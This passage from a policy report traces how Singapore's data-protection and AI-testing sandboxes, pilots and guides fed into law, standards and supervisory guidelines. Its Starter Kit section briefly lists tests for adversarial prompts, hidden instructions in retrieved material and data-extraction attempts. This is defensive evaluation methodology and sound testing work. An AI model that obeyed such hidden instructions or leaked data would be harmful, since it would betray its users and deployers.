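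The PDPC reviewed this process stage by stage. It advised in writing that the contributors did not need consent to combine and anonymise the data, provided there was no serious possibility of identifying anyone afterwards. An outside firm assessed that risk. The project took two months, and 60 data scientists took part in the competition.

This advice was useful, but it interpreted existing law. IMDA mentions no exemption, and the datathon needed neither of the proposed grounds, so it gave officials little chance to learn how those grounds would work. IMDA's *Data Regulatory Sandbox*, a web page last updated in August 2023, lists only this case study. The act required the PDPC to publish any exemption in the government gazette, so if other companies had tried the new grounds, there would be a public record.

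The sandbox's later emphasis on advice is common in the region. Tech for Good Institute's *Sandbox to Society* (2024) found that almost 90% of sandboxes in Southeast Asia focused on developing products, and only a few listed policies or regulations among their desired outcomes. Singapore's sandbox is unusual because it started with an announced legislative purpose.

### Did the sandbox shape the 2020 amendments?

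Parliament passed the amendments on 2 November 2020, and the main provisions took effect on 1 February 2021. The law includes both grounds, under new names and with different conditions.

| Ground | Proposal, July 2017 | Plan and sandbox criteria, February 2018 | Law, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice instead of consent | Asking is impractical; no expected harm | Harm is unlikely; people can opt out; no direct marketing | A risk assessment finds harm unlikely; people can opt out |
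| Legitimate purpose without consent | Asking is inappropriate; public benefit clearly outweighs harm | Public benefit outweighs harm; company discloses that it relies on this ground | The legitimate interests of the company or someone else outweigh harm; company discloses that it relies on this ground |

The sandbox criteria and the law share a good deal of wording because officials took the criteria from their own plans for the law. The overlap is therefore not evidence that the sandbox influenced the law. The PDPC issued the revised sandbox guide on 1 February 2018, the same day as its *Response to Feedback on the Public Consultation* (2018), and the two documents use nearly the same tests.

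The consultation's influence is much easier to show. It drew 68 responses. Several respondents asked how a company could tell whether getting consent was "impractical", and whether it first had to try every way of contacting someone. PDPC dropped the condition, citing this feedback. Others suggested replacing "legal or business purpose" with "legitimate interests", the term in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and PDPC made that change too.

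The second ground changed again before the bill passed. Under the 2018 plan, the benefits to the public had to outweigh the harm to the individual. Hopland, Dorwart and Zanfir-Fortuna (2020) explain in *Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act Shifts Away From a Consent-Centric Framework* that the final law lets a company weigh its own legitimate interests against that harm. Sandbox tests could have persuaded officials that the stricter version was unworkable. But the GDPR also lets companies count their own interests, so the change is at least as likely to have come from the European model.

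In *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading* (2020), S. Iswaran, who had succeeded Yaacob as minister, told Parliament that the bill's drafters had studied practice in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong and New Zealand, and had used feedback from four public consultations. He also credited businesses with a specific change, which lets companies in the same group share data to improve their products. He did not mention the sandbox in that speech or in *Closing Speech by Minister S Iswaran at 2nd Reading* (2020). He did say in the closing speech that the amendments "regularise current practices", which might include something learned in the sandbox, but the phrase is too vague to show that he was crediting it.

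Officials may have credited the sandbox in other sources. Yeong gave a keynote speech in December 2019 on how a regulator and industry can create policies together, so the commission clearly valued this sort of contact. Still, the evidence that the sandbox influenced the law consists mostly of officials' earlier statements that they intended it to inform the law. The sandbox did come before the law, but the changes with a documented cause came from consultations and foreign models.

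By 2018 Iswaran was already describing a different benefit in *Opening Remarks by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*: companies could try alternatives to consent early, then leave the sandbox and expand once the law changed. The law firm Lee & Lee had pointed out this head start over competitors in *Public Consultation for Proposed Amendments to the Singapore Personal Data Protection Act* (2017).

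### Breach notification

The same reform required companies to report serious data breaches, and here officials could learn from earlier voluntary practice. Before the amendments, the PDPC only encouraged organisations to report breaches to it if they might worry the public or harm a group of people. According to Lee & Lee, organisations reported inconsistently, and people who never heard about a breach could not protect themselves. The government proposed a duty to report because voluntary reporting had worked badly.

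How organisations responded to the request to report breaches was better evidence for a binding rule than a successful sandbox would have been. The request applied to every organisation, including those with something to hide, so officials could see what reluctant organisations did when reporting was optional. They couldn't have learned this from a sandbox made up of volunteers.

The PDPC proposed mandatory notification in July 2017, a year before the cyberattack on SingHealth, a public healthcare group, came to light. The attack may have strengthened support for the rule, but it can't have been the original reason for it. The PDPC later fined SingHealth and its technology provider a total of S$1 million.

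The PDPC first proposed that companies notify it and the people affected if a breach posed any risk of harm. Most respondents wanted a higher threshold, and the final law requires notice to individuals only if significant harm is likely. Companies must also tell the PDPC about a breach of significant scale, even if it is unlikely to cause such harm. Officials set the threshold for significant scale at 500 people, the figure they had suggested in 2017. When asked where the figure came from, Iswaran cited past enforcement cases and other countries' practice, and said that it was a matter of judgement.

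Organisations could also practise before breach notification became compulsory. In May 2019 the PDPC updated its voluntary guide to managing breaches and asked organisations that had followed it for feedback, according to TechTouch Asia's *Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission moves to strengthen accountability and drive innovation* (2019). The government had already decided to legislate, so the feedback could affect how the notification duty worked but not whether it was introduced.

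A company must now notify the commission within three calendar days of concluding that a breach is reportable. For companies with annual turnover above S$10 million in Singapore, the amendments also raised the maximum fine for breaking the act's data-protection rules from S$1 million to 10% of that turnover.

### The Data Protection Trustmark

Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark, by contrast, has stayed voluntary. It is a certificate an organisation can show customers as a sign that it handles their data responsibly. In a survey the PDPC commissioned in 2016, four in five respondents said such a scheme would improve their confidence. The PDPC planned the trustmark as the second stage of a programme that began with free guides and a self-assessment tool and ended with the amendments to the act.

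IMDA tested the certification process with eight organisations in 2018 to refine the required controls and the way assessors checked them. OnScreen Asia lists the participants as DBS Bank, the telecoms company Singtel, the online grocer RedMart, Chan Brothers Travel, the childcare centre Carpe Diem @ ITE, a hospital charity and two companies from the Fullerton health group. The participants went through the full process, and their certificates remained valid after the pilot ended.

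IMDA ran both the pilot and the trustmark scheme, so the pilot could feed directly into the scheme. But IMDA based the trustmark's main requirements on Singapore's existing data-protection act and on principles from the OECD and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). For example, IMDA already knew that it wanted organisations to have a breach plan, but the pilot participants could help decide what counted as proof of a good one.

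The trustmark launched in 2019, and 37 organisations held it by November 2020. In July 2025 the government announced that it would become a national standard, SS 714:2025. The change affected three parts of the scheme:

- **Requirements.** The original trustmark covered an organisation's policies, its handling of risks and its plan for breaches. The government revised the requirements to match global benchmarks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore new tools for data and AI* (2025), and DPEX Network's *New DPTM Standards, AI Assurance Testing, Spotlighting PETs at PDP Week 2025* (2025) adds international best practices.
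- **Certifiers.** Under the original scheme, IMDA issued the certificate itself once it was satisfied with an assessment. With a published national standard, independent certification bodies can judge organisations against a text that IMDA does not control alone.
- **Oversight.** Singapore's national accreditation body, the Singapore Accreditation Council, checks the competence of certification bodies. This puts a layer of supervision between the government's privacy officials and the companies that seek certificates.

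The standard came seven years after the pilot, and the law underwent a major change in between. The pilot helped create the scheme that the government later promoted, but the stated reason for the new requirements was international alignment. They therefore more likely came from foreign standards than from anything the eight organisations did in 2018.

A company can still legally ignore SS 714, but its customers may press it to comply. Iswaran told Parliament in 2020 that organisations with the trustmark required their suppliers and contractors to meet the same standards. A small payroll company could therefore have to meet the standard to keep a large client.

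### The Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Sandbox

IMDA and the PDPC opened a more technical sandbox in 2022 for privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let organisations use data while revealing less of it. In federated learning, for instance, hospitals each train a model on their own patients' records and share only the resulting changes to the model. With multi-party computation, companies calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where software can process data that even the machine's operator cannot read.

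Companies apply with a concrete problem. The first projects had to fit one of three types: finding customers common to two datasets, learning more about those customers, or making more data available for AI. IMDA later added a fourth type for generative AI. At the launch, OpenGov Asia reported that participants would get funding, regulatory advice and access to a panel of technology suppliers. According to Datasphere Initiative's *Singapore's IMDA PETs Sandbox*, IMDA also uses the projects to identify regulatory gaps and gather evidence for future data policies.

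Regulators, technical experts and participants design the tests together because the legal answer can depend on an engineering choice. In federated learning, for example, the model updates that a hospital shares may reveal something about individual patients. Engineers can add random noise to hide this, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. The regulator has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough, and it can do so much better by examining the system than by reading a general description. Separating the salt from the matched records in the datathon raised the same kind of question.

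MLex's *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator* calls the sandbox the clearest example of how the PDPC's work is changing. Companies mostly accept that privacy law applies to AI, but before they release a product, they want to know how the PDPC will interpret that law.

The sandbox has so far led mainly to guidance. In July 2025 the government published a PETs adoption guide for businesses, with a tool for evaluating the technologies and a checklist for implementing them, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *New initiatives announced to help businesses protect data and deploy AI*. Officials had plenty of material from three years of projects, but they may also have drawn on suppliers' manuals and academic research, so the guide is only modest evidence of the projects' influence.

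In July 2026 IMDA and the PDPC published a guide on federated learning, updated another on synthetic data and announced new sandbox cases with Singapore General Hospital and the payments company Ant International, as MLex (2026) reported. The cases apply trusted execution environments and multi-party computation to medical imaging and payment risks. The next day, IMDA launched a second version of the sandbox with grants, technical guidance and help for particular sectors. Galvez (2026) reports that IMDA is also working with other Southeast Asian governments on a regional report due in early 2027.

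None of this obliges a company to use PETs, but the guidance could gain some force through the existing act, which requires organisations to make "reasonable" security arrangements for personal data. As a technology becomes cheap and well documented, a company that suffers a breach may find it harder to argue that it was reasonable not to use it. The PDPC could rule that it was unreasonable in an enforcement case, without asking Parliament for a new rule.

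### The British and Norwegian sandboxes

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened its sandbox in 2019. It chose ten organisations from 64 applications for the trial phase, including Heathrow Airport, NHS Digital, the drug company Novartis and Onfido, which checks people's identities online. Participants still had to obey data-protection law, but the ICO assured them that an accidental breach during sandbox work would not immediately lead to enforcement.

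The ICO publishes exit reports that name the participant, describe the product and explain the legal questions that came up. Outsiders can therefore compare a project with later guidance, which is rarely possible with the FCA's sandbox or with Singapore's unnamed data contributors. Jisc, a trial participant that provides digital services to British universities, used the ICO's sandbox to work on a code of practice for universities that analyse data to spot students with poor mental health. Universities can adopt the code, but it does not bind them.

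The project with Yoti, whose software estimates a person's age from their face, shows how hard it is to trace influence even with a public report. The ICO concluded in 2022 that this use did not involve specially protected biometric data, because the software did not try to identify anyone. It made the same distinction in its general guidance on biometrics two years later. But British law gives biometric data this special protection only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. The ICO could have written the same guidance by reading the statute, although the project let it try out that reading on a real product.

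Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, started with a narrower sandbox, open only to AI projects. It selected four projects from 25 applications for the first round in 2021. The participants included NAV, the national welfare agency, and Secure Practice, a start-up that trains employees to recognise fraudulent emails. Datatilsynet cannot grant exemptions from the GDPR, so it works with participants on how to comply and then publishes a report that others can use.

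NAV wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, so that its staff could decide whom to invite to a follow-up meeting. The project found a firmer legal basis for using such a tool to support staff than for training it on the records of people previously on sick leave. Datatilsynet could explain this problem to other public agencies, but only new legislation could give NAV a power that the law had left unclear.

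## How did Singapore's AI testing toolkit lead to a proposed international standard?

IMDA, the agency that ran Singapore's trustmark pilot, has tried to extend its work on AI testing beyond Singapore. In 2022 it released software for checking conventional machine-learning models. It later arranged for outside firms to test 17 AI applications and drew on what they learned to write a guide for developers. In April 2026 it announced a proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI that produces text. Officials say the proposed standard builds on this earlier work. The public text of the proposal shares the guide's general approach but leaves out most of the specifics, and the project began before IMDA had finished the guide.

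### From AI Verify to Project Moonshot

IMDA launched its first toolkit, AI Verify, in May 2022. One part is a checklist based on eleven principles of AI governance, including transparency, safety, fairness, accountability and human oversight. A company works through the process checks for each principle and keeps documents as evidence. Under safety, for example, it should show that it regularly tests for possible harms. The other part is software that runs technical tests of the model's fairness, explainability and robustness. A company can choose among ten ways of comparing how its model treats different groups. After testing, the company gets a report to show customers or regulators, with no overall pass or fail.

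IMDA looked to international standards early on. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a document that matches AI Verify's process checks to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Another matches them to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company could therefore do the Singaporean checks and reuse the evidence abroad. The chair of the international subcommittee on AI standards, which is now responsible for Singapore's proposal, publicly praised the ISO/IEC 42001 document.

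In June 2023 IMDA made the software open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop it with industry. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the premier members that helped set the foundation's direction. The foundation had about 200 member organisations by the 2025 pilot, according to its *What's next*.

AI Verify's technical tests suited models that sort or predict, such as one that decides whether to approve a loan. They were little use for chatbots, which can answer the same question in many different ways. In October 2023 IMDA and the foundation opened the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, in which model developers, deployers and testing firms tried out methods for judging such systems. They worked from a shared catalogue of tests for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, which also recommended a minimum set of safety tests for developers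 to run before release. In one sandbox project, the testing firm Resaro examined a search assistant at Singapore Airlines, and the partners developed a method for checking whether its answers were faithful to the documents it had retrieved.

Project Moonshot, a free, open-source toolkit for testing LLMs and the applications built on them, followed in 2024. It combines benchmarking and red teaming. In benchmarking, the tester gives the system a fixed set of prompts and scores the responses. In red teaming, people or other AI models probe the system for weaknesses and adapt their prompts to its replies.

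### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

By 2025 the foundation's staff thought the industry was testing models much more thoroughly than the products built on them. A hospital's summarising tool, for instance, can retrieve the wrong patient's record even if its underlying model is safe. IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot that February to find out how to test whole applications. Testing ran in March and April, and the organisers presented the results in May. One of the pilot's declared aims from the start was to provide "inputs into future standards" for technical testing.

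The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one LLM or a model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be in use or intended for use, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- Participants had to run technical tests. Reviewing a company's procedures did not count.
- They had to test the application, and not only the model underneath.
- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

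The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half the organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Canada, France, Taiwan and the United States. The deployers included Changi Airport, the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, and Synapxe, which runs technology for Singapore's public health system. Advai, a testing firm that also works on the FCA's AI Live Testing, tested CheckMate, a service that checks suspected scams and online claims.

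Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven were in beta or open only to a limited group. Five served customers or the public, and the other 12 were for staff. In 12 of the 17, a person was involved in the workflow. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, 15 of the applications summarised text and 13 used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system bases its answer on documents it looks up. Few acted as agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The pilot's lessons therefore apply better to office tools with human checks than to public chatbots or autonomous systems.

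AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot's main report, focuses more on how to test than on how often the applications failed. Deployers cared most about accuracy and robustness, industry-specific rules, and harmful content. They rarely found off-the-shelf benchmarks useful, except for checking harmful content in public-facing products. Most testers wrote their own questions for each application, and many added red teaming or simulated users to look for rare failures. They usually had humans, a second LLM, or both judge the answers.

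Based on this experience, the foundation recommended that organisations choose risks to fit the application, expect to build their own test data, check the steps inside the application as well as its final output, and have people calibrate any LLM used as a judge. It warned that checking intermediate steps is necessary for AI agents.

Finding rare failures by brute force turned out to require an impractical number of prompts. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the guide that followed the pilot, cites the pilot's report for the rule of thumb that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts per risk. This figure looks much too low. If each prompt has an independent 0.01% chance of failing, 10,000 prompts will produce at least one failure only about 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and reaching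 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The correction strengthens the case that brute force is impractical, but a standard that copied the 10,000 figure would repeat the error.

### One case from risk to threshold

Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, sells software that scores job candidates' answers to interview questions. The testing firm Asenion, then called Fairly AI, examined the software in the pilot. One concern was that it might give some groups lower scores for equally good answers. The other was a New York City law that requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the test was designed around the city's guidance.

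Asenion and Mind Interview created synthetic candidates who differed in gender, race or both, and gave them all the same answers. If the software consistently scored one group lower, the quality of the answers could not be the reason.

They took the threshold from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's success rate may indicate bias, and warrants a closer look, if it is below 80% of the reference group's. IMDA gives the example of an employer that hires 50 of 100 applicants from a majority group and 30 of 100 from a minority group. The minority's rate is 60% of the majority's, which is below the threshold.

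The threshold is rather lenient for this kind of test because the American rule was written for real applicants, whose qualifications differ. In Asenion's test, the answers were identical and only gender changed. If 50 of 100 male profiles and 41 of 100 female profiles had passed, the ratio would have been 82%, still above the threshold. Elsewhere in the guide, IMDA recommends a more direct measure for such tests, the share of decisions that flip when the tester changes one detail.

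IMDA's account of the case describes the method and the threshold but not the scores. The threshold came from an American regulator, so the case shows that a pilot can pass on existing rules as well as create new ones.

### What developers should do under the Starter Kit

IMDA published a draft of the Starter Kit in May 2025, alongside the pilot's results, and took comments until 25 June. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said that officials had put the pilot's lessons into the kit, according to GovInsider's *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation* (2025). Version 1.0, released in January 2026, is voluntary and sets out three steps: choose the relevant risks and a threshold for each, run the tests, and compare the results with the thresholds. Developers test the whole application first. If it does badly, they test its parts to find the cause.

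| Risk | What the developer tests | Typical measure | Parts to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Questions with known answers, and off-topic questions that the application should decline | Share of claims that are correct; share of the necessary facts included | Document retrieval |
| Bias in decision making | Outcomes and errors across groups; the same case with one detail changed, such as gender | Gaps between groups; share of decisions that flip | Model, instructions, input filters |
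| Undesirable content | Harmful requests, from blatant to subtle, and harmless ones that resemble them | Share of harmful replies; share of legitimate requests refused | Instructions, input and output filters |
| Data leakage | Attempts to extract records that the application can reach, or markers planted for the test | Share of attempts that succeed; number of turns needed | Instructions, output filters |
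| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Attacks typed by a user, and instructions hidden in material that the application reads | Resistance to each kind of attack | Instructions, input and output filters |

The guide includes several of the pilot's cases. In one, the firm AIDX tested Synapxe's public health chatbot for harmful content, using about 500 benchmark questions, 700 adversarial prompts and 14 methods of attack. It scored each reply on a five-point scale, from full refusal to full compliance with an inappropriate request. AIDX found that synthetic prompts alone were not enough and that testers had to include realistic user behaviour. In another case, Resaro checked an anti-money-laundering assistant made by the company Tookitaki on 400 samples, a quarter of which contained deliberate flaws, such as missing values, because real bank records have flaws too.

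IMDA does not set a universal pass mark. An organisation should choose its own thresholds before testing, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. For illegal content and topics such as self-harm, the benchmark threshold should be zero failures. In other cases, the developer might require the application to do at least as well as a human, the underlying model or the previous version. GovTech, the government's technology agency, tests public-sector chatbots with 1,600 prompts and by default expects 95% of responses to be safe. A single failure on a high-stakes topic requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

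The six banks in the invented example could therefore all follow the Starter Kit and still choose different limits on false answers. A bank could also relax its limit after the test if it had a good justification, such as a new safeguard elsewhere in the process. That flexibility is sensible for an honest developer, but a developer could also use it to avoid delaying a launch.

IMDA recommends testing an application with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broader one, with more for riskier uses. An application that passes all 50 prompts could still have a true failure rate of up to 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 prompts and no failures, the upper limit is 1.5%. Samples of this size are large enough to catch common problems before launch, but much too small to support a claim that serious failures are rare.

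#### What changed after the consultation

The draft covered four risks. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added a fifth, bias in decision making, along with tests for it and the Mind Interview case. It also widened the first risk from hallucination to "hallucination and inaccuracy". The final title refers to reliability as well as safety.

It is hard to tell what led to the new chapter on bias, because IMDA credits the pilot, the consultation, industry workshops, government experts and published research together. Asenion had already tested Mind Interview when the draft came out without a chapter on bias, so the pilot alone does not seem to have been enough to get bias included, unless IMDA ran out of time.

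The pilot's influence on the rest of the guide is much clearer. IMDA names the pilot as a source, and its four recommendations all reappear as practical advice. But these recommendations were not unique to the pilot. IMDA also cites Stanford University and the AI company Anthropic for its advice on test data.

### How Moonshot scores a system

IMDA is gradually adding the Starter Kit's tests to Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to use an earlier version, which covers the draft's four risks. The user connects an application, selects a risk such as data disclosure and decides how many prompts to run. Moonshot sends the prompts and passes the replies to an evaluator, which in the foundation's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o. Moonshot then scores the application on that test's metric and converts the score into a grade from A to E. The user can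 also download every prompt, reply and evaluation.

The grade is the closest thing to a common mark in Singapore's toolkit, but the foundation tells users to decide for themselves what is acceptable. How informative a grade is depends on the number of prompts and the choice of evaluator. For AILuminate, a benchmark on harmful content, the foundation chose a version of Meta's Llama Guard as the evaluator because it missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives.

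MLCommons, an industry consortium, develops AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation. The public test set has 100 prompts for each of 12 types of harm, and Moonshot includes nine of those types. IMDA recommends AILuminate for Western contexts. When the Starter Kit came out, IMDA was still developing equivalent benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia, so Singaporean developers had to use other local datasets in the meantime.

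### The terms of the Assurance Sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each project lasts up to three months, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Unlike a regulatory sandbox such as the FCA's, the scheme offers no legal relief, and participants can complete it without a regulator watching.

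IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms:

- **Results.** Test results stay confidential to the tester and the company that built or deployed the application. IMDA, the foundation and other regulators see them only if one of those two explicitly asks to share them and the recipient agrees.
- **Regulators.** Singapore's regulators may join, at least as observers, to inform their own requirements for AI testing. A participant that doesn't want them involved can decline.
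- **Certification.** Participants get no certificate or regulatory approval. Regulators are not expected to offer "regulatory certainty" even if they take part.
- **Publication.** Participants have to publish some details in a fixed format, including the risks, test methods, tools, thresholds, difficulties and effort involved. They do not have to publish the results.

The organisers also want each project to involve something new, such as a type of application or an industry the pilot did not cover. Participants do not have to follow the Starter Kit or use Moonshot, but the organisers ask for reasons when a participant skips part of the guide. These reasons could be especially useful to anyone drafting a standard, since they show which advice practitioners ignore. The scheme is less useful for learning how often products fail. The FCA's sandbox, by contrast, requires each firm to send the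 regulator a final report.

IMDA and the foundation do not charge for their help, though testing firms may charge participants. Some firms had earlier worked for free in the hope of finding customers. In 2025 the organisers were working on a plan to pay part of the testers' fees, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

### The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8

The pilot's participants had asked for common standards on what to test and how. Yifan Jia of AIDX wanted results from different tools and vendors to be comparable. Participants described the goal as two testers reaching the same outcome when they test the same system.

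On 20 April 2026, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the national standards agency, announced that Singapore had proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8. The announcement coincided with a meeting in Singapore of the joint AI standards subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which more than 250 experts from over 35 national standards bodies were due to attend. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts on benchmarking* (2026), the standard builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Assurance Sandbox. The same document describes the standard as the first of its kind for testing generative AI, although Part 7 of the series covers red teaming (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*).

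The project was already under way by April. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's project list, gives its start date as 12 September 2025, after the pilot and the draft Starter Kit but four months before version 1.0.

In mid-2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, meaning the subcommittee had accepted and registered it. A working group had prepared a draft, but national bodies still had to comment and vote before publication. The planned document is a Technical Specification, which ISO uses instead of a full International Standard when a subject is still developing or full agreement may take longer.

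Working-group drafts are not public, so outsiders can compare the Starter Kit only with the proposal. BSI, the British standards body, posted the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*.

| | Starter Kit, version 1.0 | Proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Text applications built on LLMs | Generative AI systems that take text prompts and return text |
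| Methods | Benchmarking and red teaming together | Benchmarking and red teaming together |
| Scope of red teaming | Conversations that may be hostile or ordinary | Attacks through prompts |
| Risks | Five, with detailed tests | Several similar risks, named as examples |
| Tests of internal parts | Retrieval, filters and instructions | Not mentioned |
| Number of prompts | Rough minimums | Left out deliberately |
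| Pass marks | Chosen by each organisation, with zero failures for some content | Not mentioned |
| Tools | Moonshot and a list of benchmarks | Moonshot and Inspect, as examples |

The two documents share a general method. Both describe benchmarking and red teaming as complementary, and distinguish red teaming through prompts from wider cybersecurity testing. Both also cover how to analyse and interpret results. The proposal also covers documentation, which would help an outsider check a tester's work.

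This overlap is only modest evidence that Singapore's toolkit shaped the proposal. The proposal attributes the combination of methods to the practice of government AI safety institutes in general. It cites a Japanese guide to red teaming and two joint testing exercises by an international network of institutes, the later one in February 2025. It names Moonshot, but only alongside Inspect, the British institute's tool, and does not mention the pilot or the Starter Kit. The final Starter Kit came too late to influence the proposal, but it could well influence the working group's draft, especially if Singapore's experts bring it to meetings, as the April announcement suggests they intend to.

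The proposed standard would set out what a good assessment has to cover but would not give quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, which may disappoint the pilot's participants. Two testers could follow it, one using 50 prompts and the other 5,000, and reach different verdicts on the same chatbot. A committee has good reasons to avoid fixed numbers while methods are changing, and leaving them out would also avoid repeating the pilot's mistake about sample sizes. But leaving more choices to testers will make their results less comparable.

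The limit to text may also soon be outdated. In October 2026 IMDA released a second guide, for testing AI agents. It tells testers to examine an agent's actions throughout a task as well as the final result, much as the pilot had recommended the year before. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the guide draws on work in the Assurance Sandbox.

### What could make the standard binding

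Like other technical standards, ISO/IEC 42119-8 would be voluntary until a law, regulator or contract relied on it. For example, a hospital's contract could require its chatbot supplier to provide a test report that follows the standard. The standard would still be voluntary if Singapore adopted it as a national standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

The Starter Kit already has a limited consequence of this kind. The pilot's participants had asked for a way to accredit testing firms, and one of the organisers' aims was to lay a foundation for accreditation. In May 2026 the minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced a scheme to accredit these firms, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). Under AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical services against guidelines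 such as the Starter Kit and review its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

The first five firms, announced on 14 October 2026, were AIDX, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot, and they stand to gain business if more customers demand accredited tests.

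A testing firm that cannot meet the guidelines may therefore miss out on accreditation and the customers it brings. But a chatbot developer can hire an accredited firm, an unaccredited one or none at all. Even a test by an accredited firm does not certify that the chatbot is safe.

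## How did AI toolkits for banks become supervisory guidelines in Singapore?

In finance, Singapore has already gone from voluntary toolkits to guidelines that supervisors will use to judge firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published AI principles in 2018, then convened industry groups that wrote testing methods, software and handbooks. In 2024 it examined how large banks managed their AI, and on 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines for every financial institution in the country. MAS's examination of the banks probably did more than the toolkits to shape the guidelines.

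### The FEAT principles and Veritas

FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. MAS wrote the principles with a committee of industry representatives. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* notes that there are 14 of them. Most are a sentence long. For example, a firm should not let AI systematically disadvantage a group of people unless it can justify the decision. It should also take responsibility for both the models it buys and those it builds.

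The voluntary principles left firms to work out how to measure a disadvantage, so MAS convened Veritas, a consortium of banks, insurers and technology companies, to develop methods. The consortium published its first fairness method in January 2021, with case studies on credit scoring and marketing that involved UOB and HSBC. It covered the other three FEAT themes in 2022 and released open-source software, which it updated in June 2023. Unlike AI Verify, which IMDA designed for any industry, Veritas dealt only with finance.

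The fairness method has five parts. A firm describes what its system is for and whom it could harm, then checks the data and model for unintended bias. It measures whether any group is worse off, justifies any use of personal attributes such as sex or age, and plans how to monitor the system after launch.

### A fairness assessment of a lending model

This example uses invented figures to show how such an assessment works. A bank wants to know whether its model for approving or rejecting personal loan applications treats women fairly. It tests the model on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group, 800 people would repay and 200 would not.

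The bank first chooses a metric. It decides that the worst harm is refusing someone who would have repaid, so it uses equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among creditworthy applicants only. The model approves 680 of the 800 creditworthy men (85%) and 600 of the 800 creditworthy women (75%). The gap of 10 percentage points exceeds the limit of five that the bank had set beforehand.

The bank's analysts find that they could narrow the gap either by lowering the score every applicant needs or by removing a variable for unbroken years of employment, which penalises people who took time off to raise children. A repaid loan earns the bank $1,000, and a bad loan costs it $4,000.

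| Option | Creditworthy men approved | Creditworthy women approved | Gap | Bad loans | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 110 | $840,000 |
| Lower the cutoff for everyone | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 160 | $760,000 |
| Remove the employment variable | 84% | 80% | 4 points | 120 | $832,000 |

The bank removes the variable because doing so meets its limit and costs only about 1% of profit. As a result, forty more creditworthy women and eight fewer creditworthy men get loans. The bank records these numbers and its reasons. It could also have closed the gap by setting a lower cutoff for women alone, but that would have meant using sex directly in its decisions, which FEAT allows only with a justification.

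The result depends heavily on the choice of metric. If the current model also approves 60 men and 50 women who would not repay, its overall approval rates are 74% for men and 65% for women. The women's rate is 88% of the men's, so the model would pass the American four-fifths rule that Asenion used in IMDA's pilot, and the bank might have kept the model unchanged.

Real assessments are also less certain than this one. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has to estimate how many rejected applicants were creditworthy.

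### MindForge and the bank review

Veritas had started with models that score or sort customers. After chatbots became popular, MAS launched Project MindForge in mid-2023 to study generative AI in finance. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, the first phase ended that November with a risk framework for using the technology. Insurers and capital markets firms joined in the second phase, which led to the toolkit of March 2026.

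In mid-2024, MAS also examined the banks directly through a thematic review, in which a supervisor looks at the same subject at several firms. That December, it published its observations in an information paper on AI model risk management. The paper described good practices at the banks, such as committees that bring together different departments to oversee AI, and inventories of where a bank uses it. It also described how banks ranked their uses of AI by their possible impact, the complexity of the technology and how much the bank relied on it.

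A bank cannot easily refuse its supervisor's request for documents, so a supervisory review is more likely than a consortium of volunteers to uncover weak practices. However, MAS reviewed only selected banks, and many of the firms the Guidelines now cover are much smaller or in a different business.

### What MAS expects of firms

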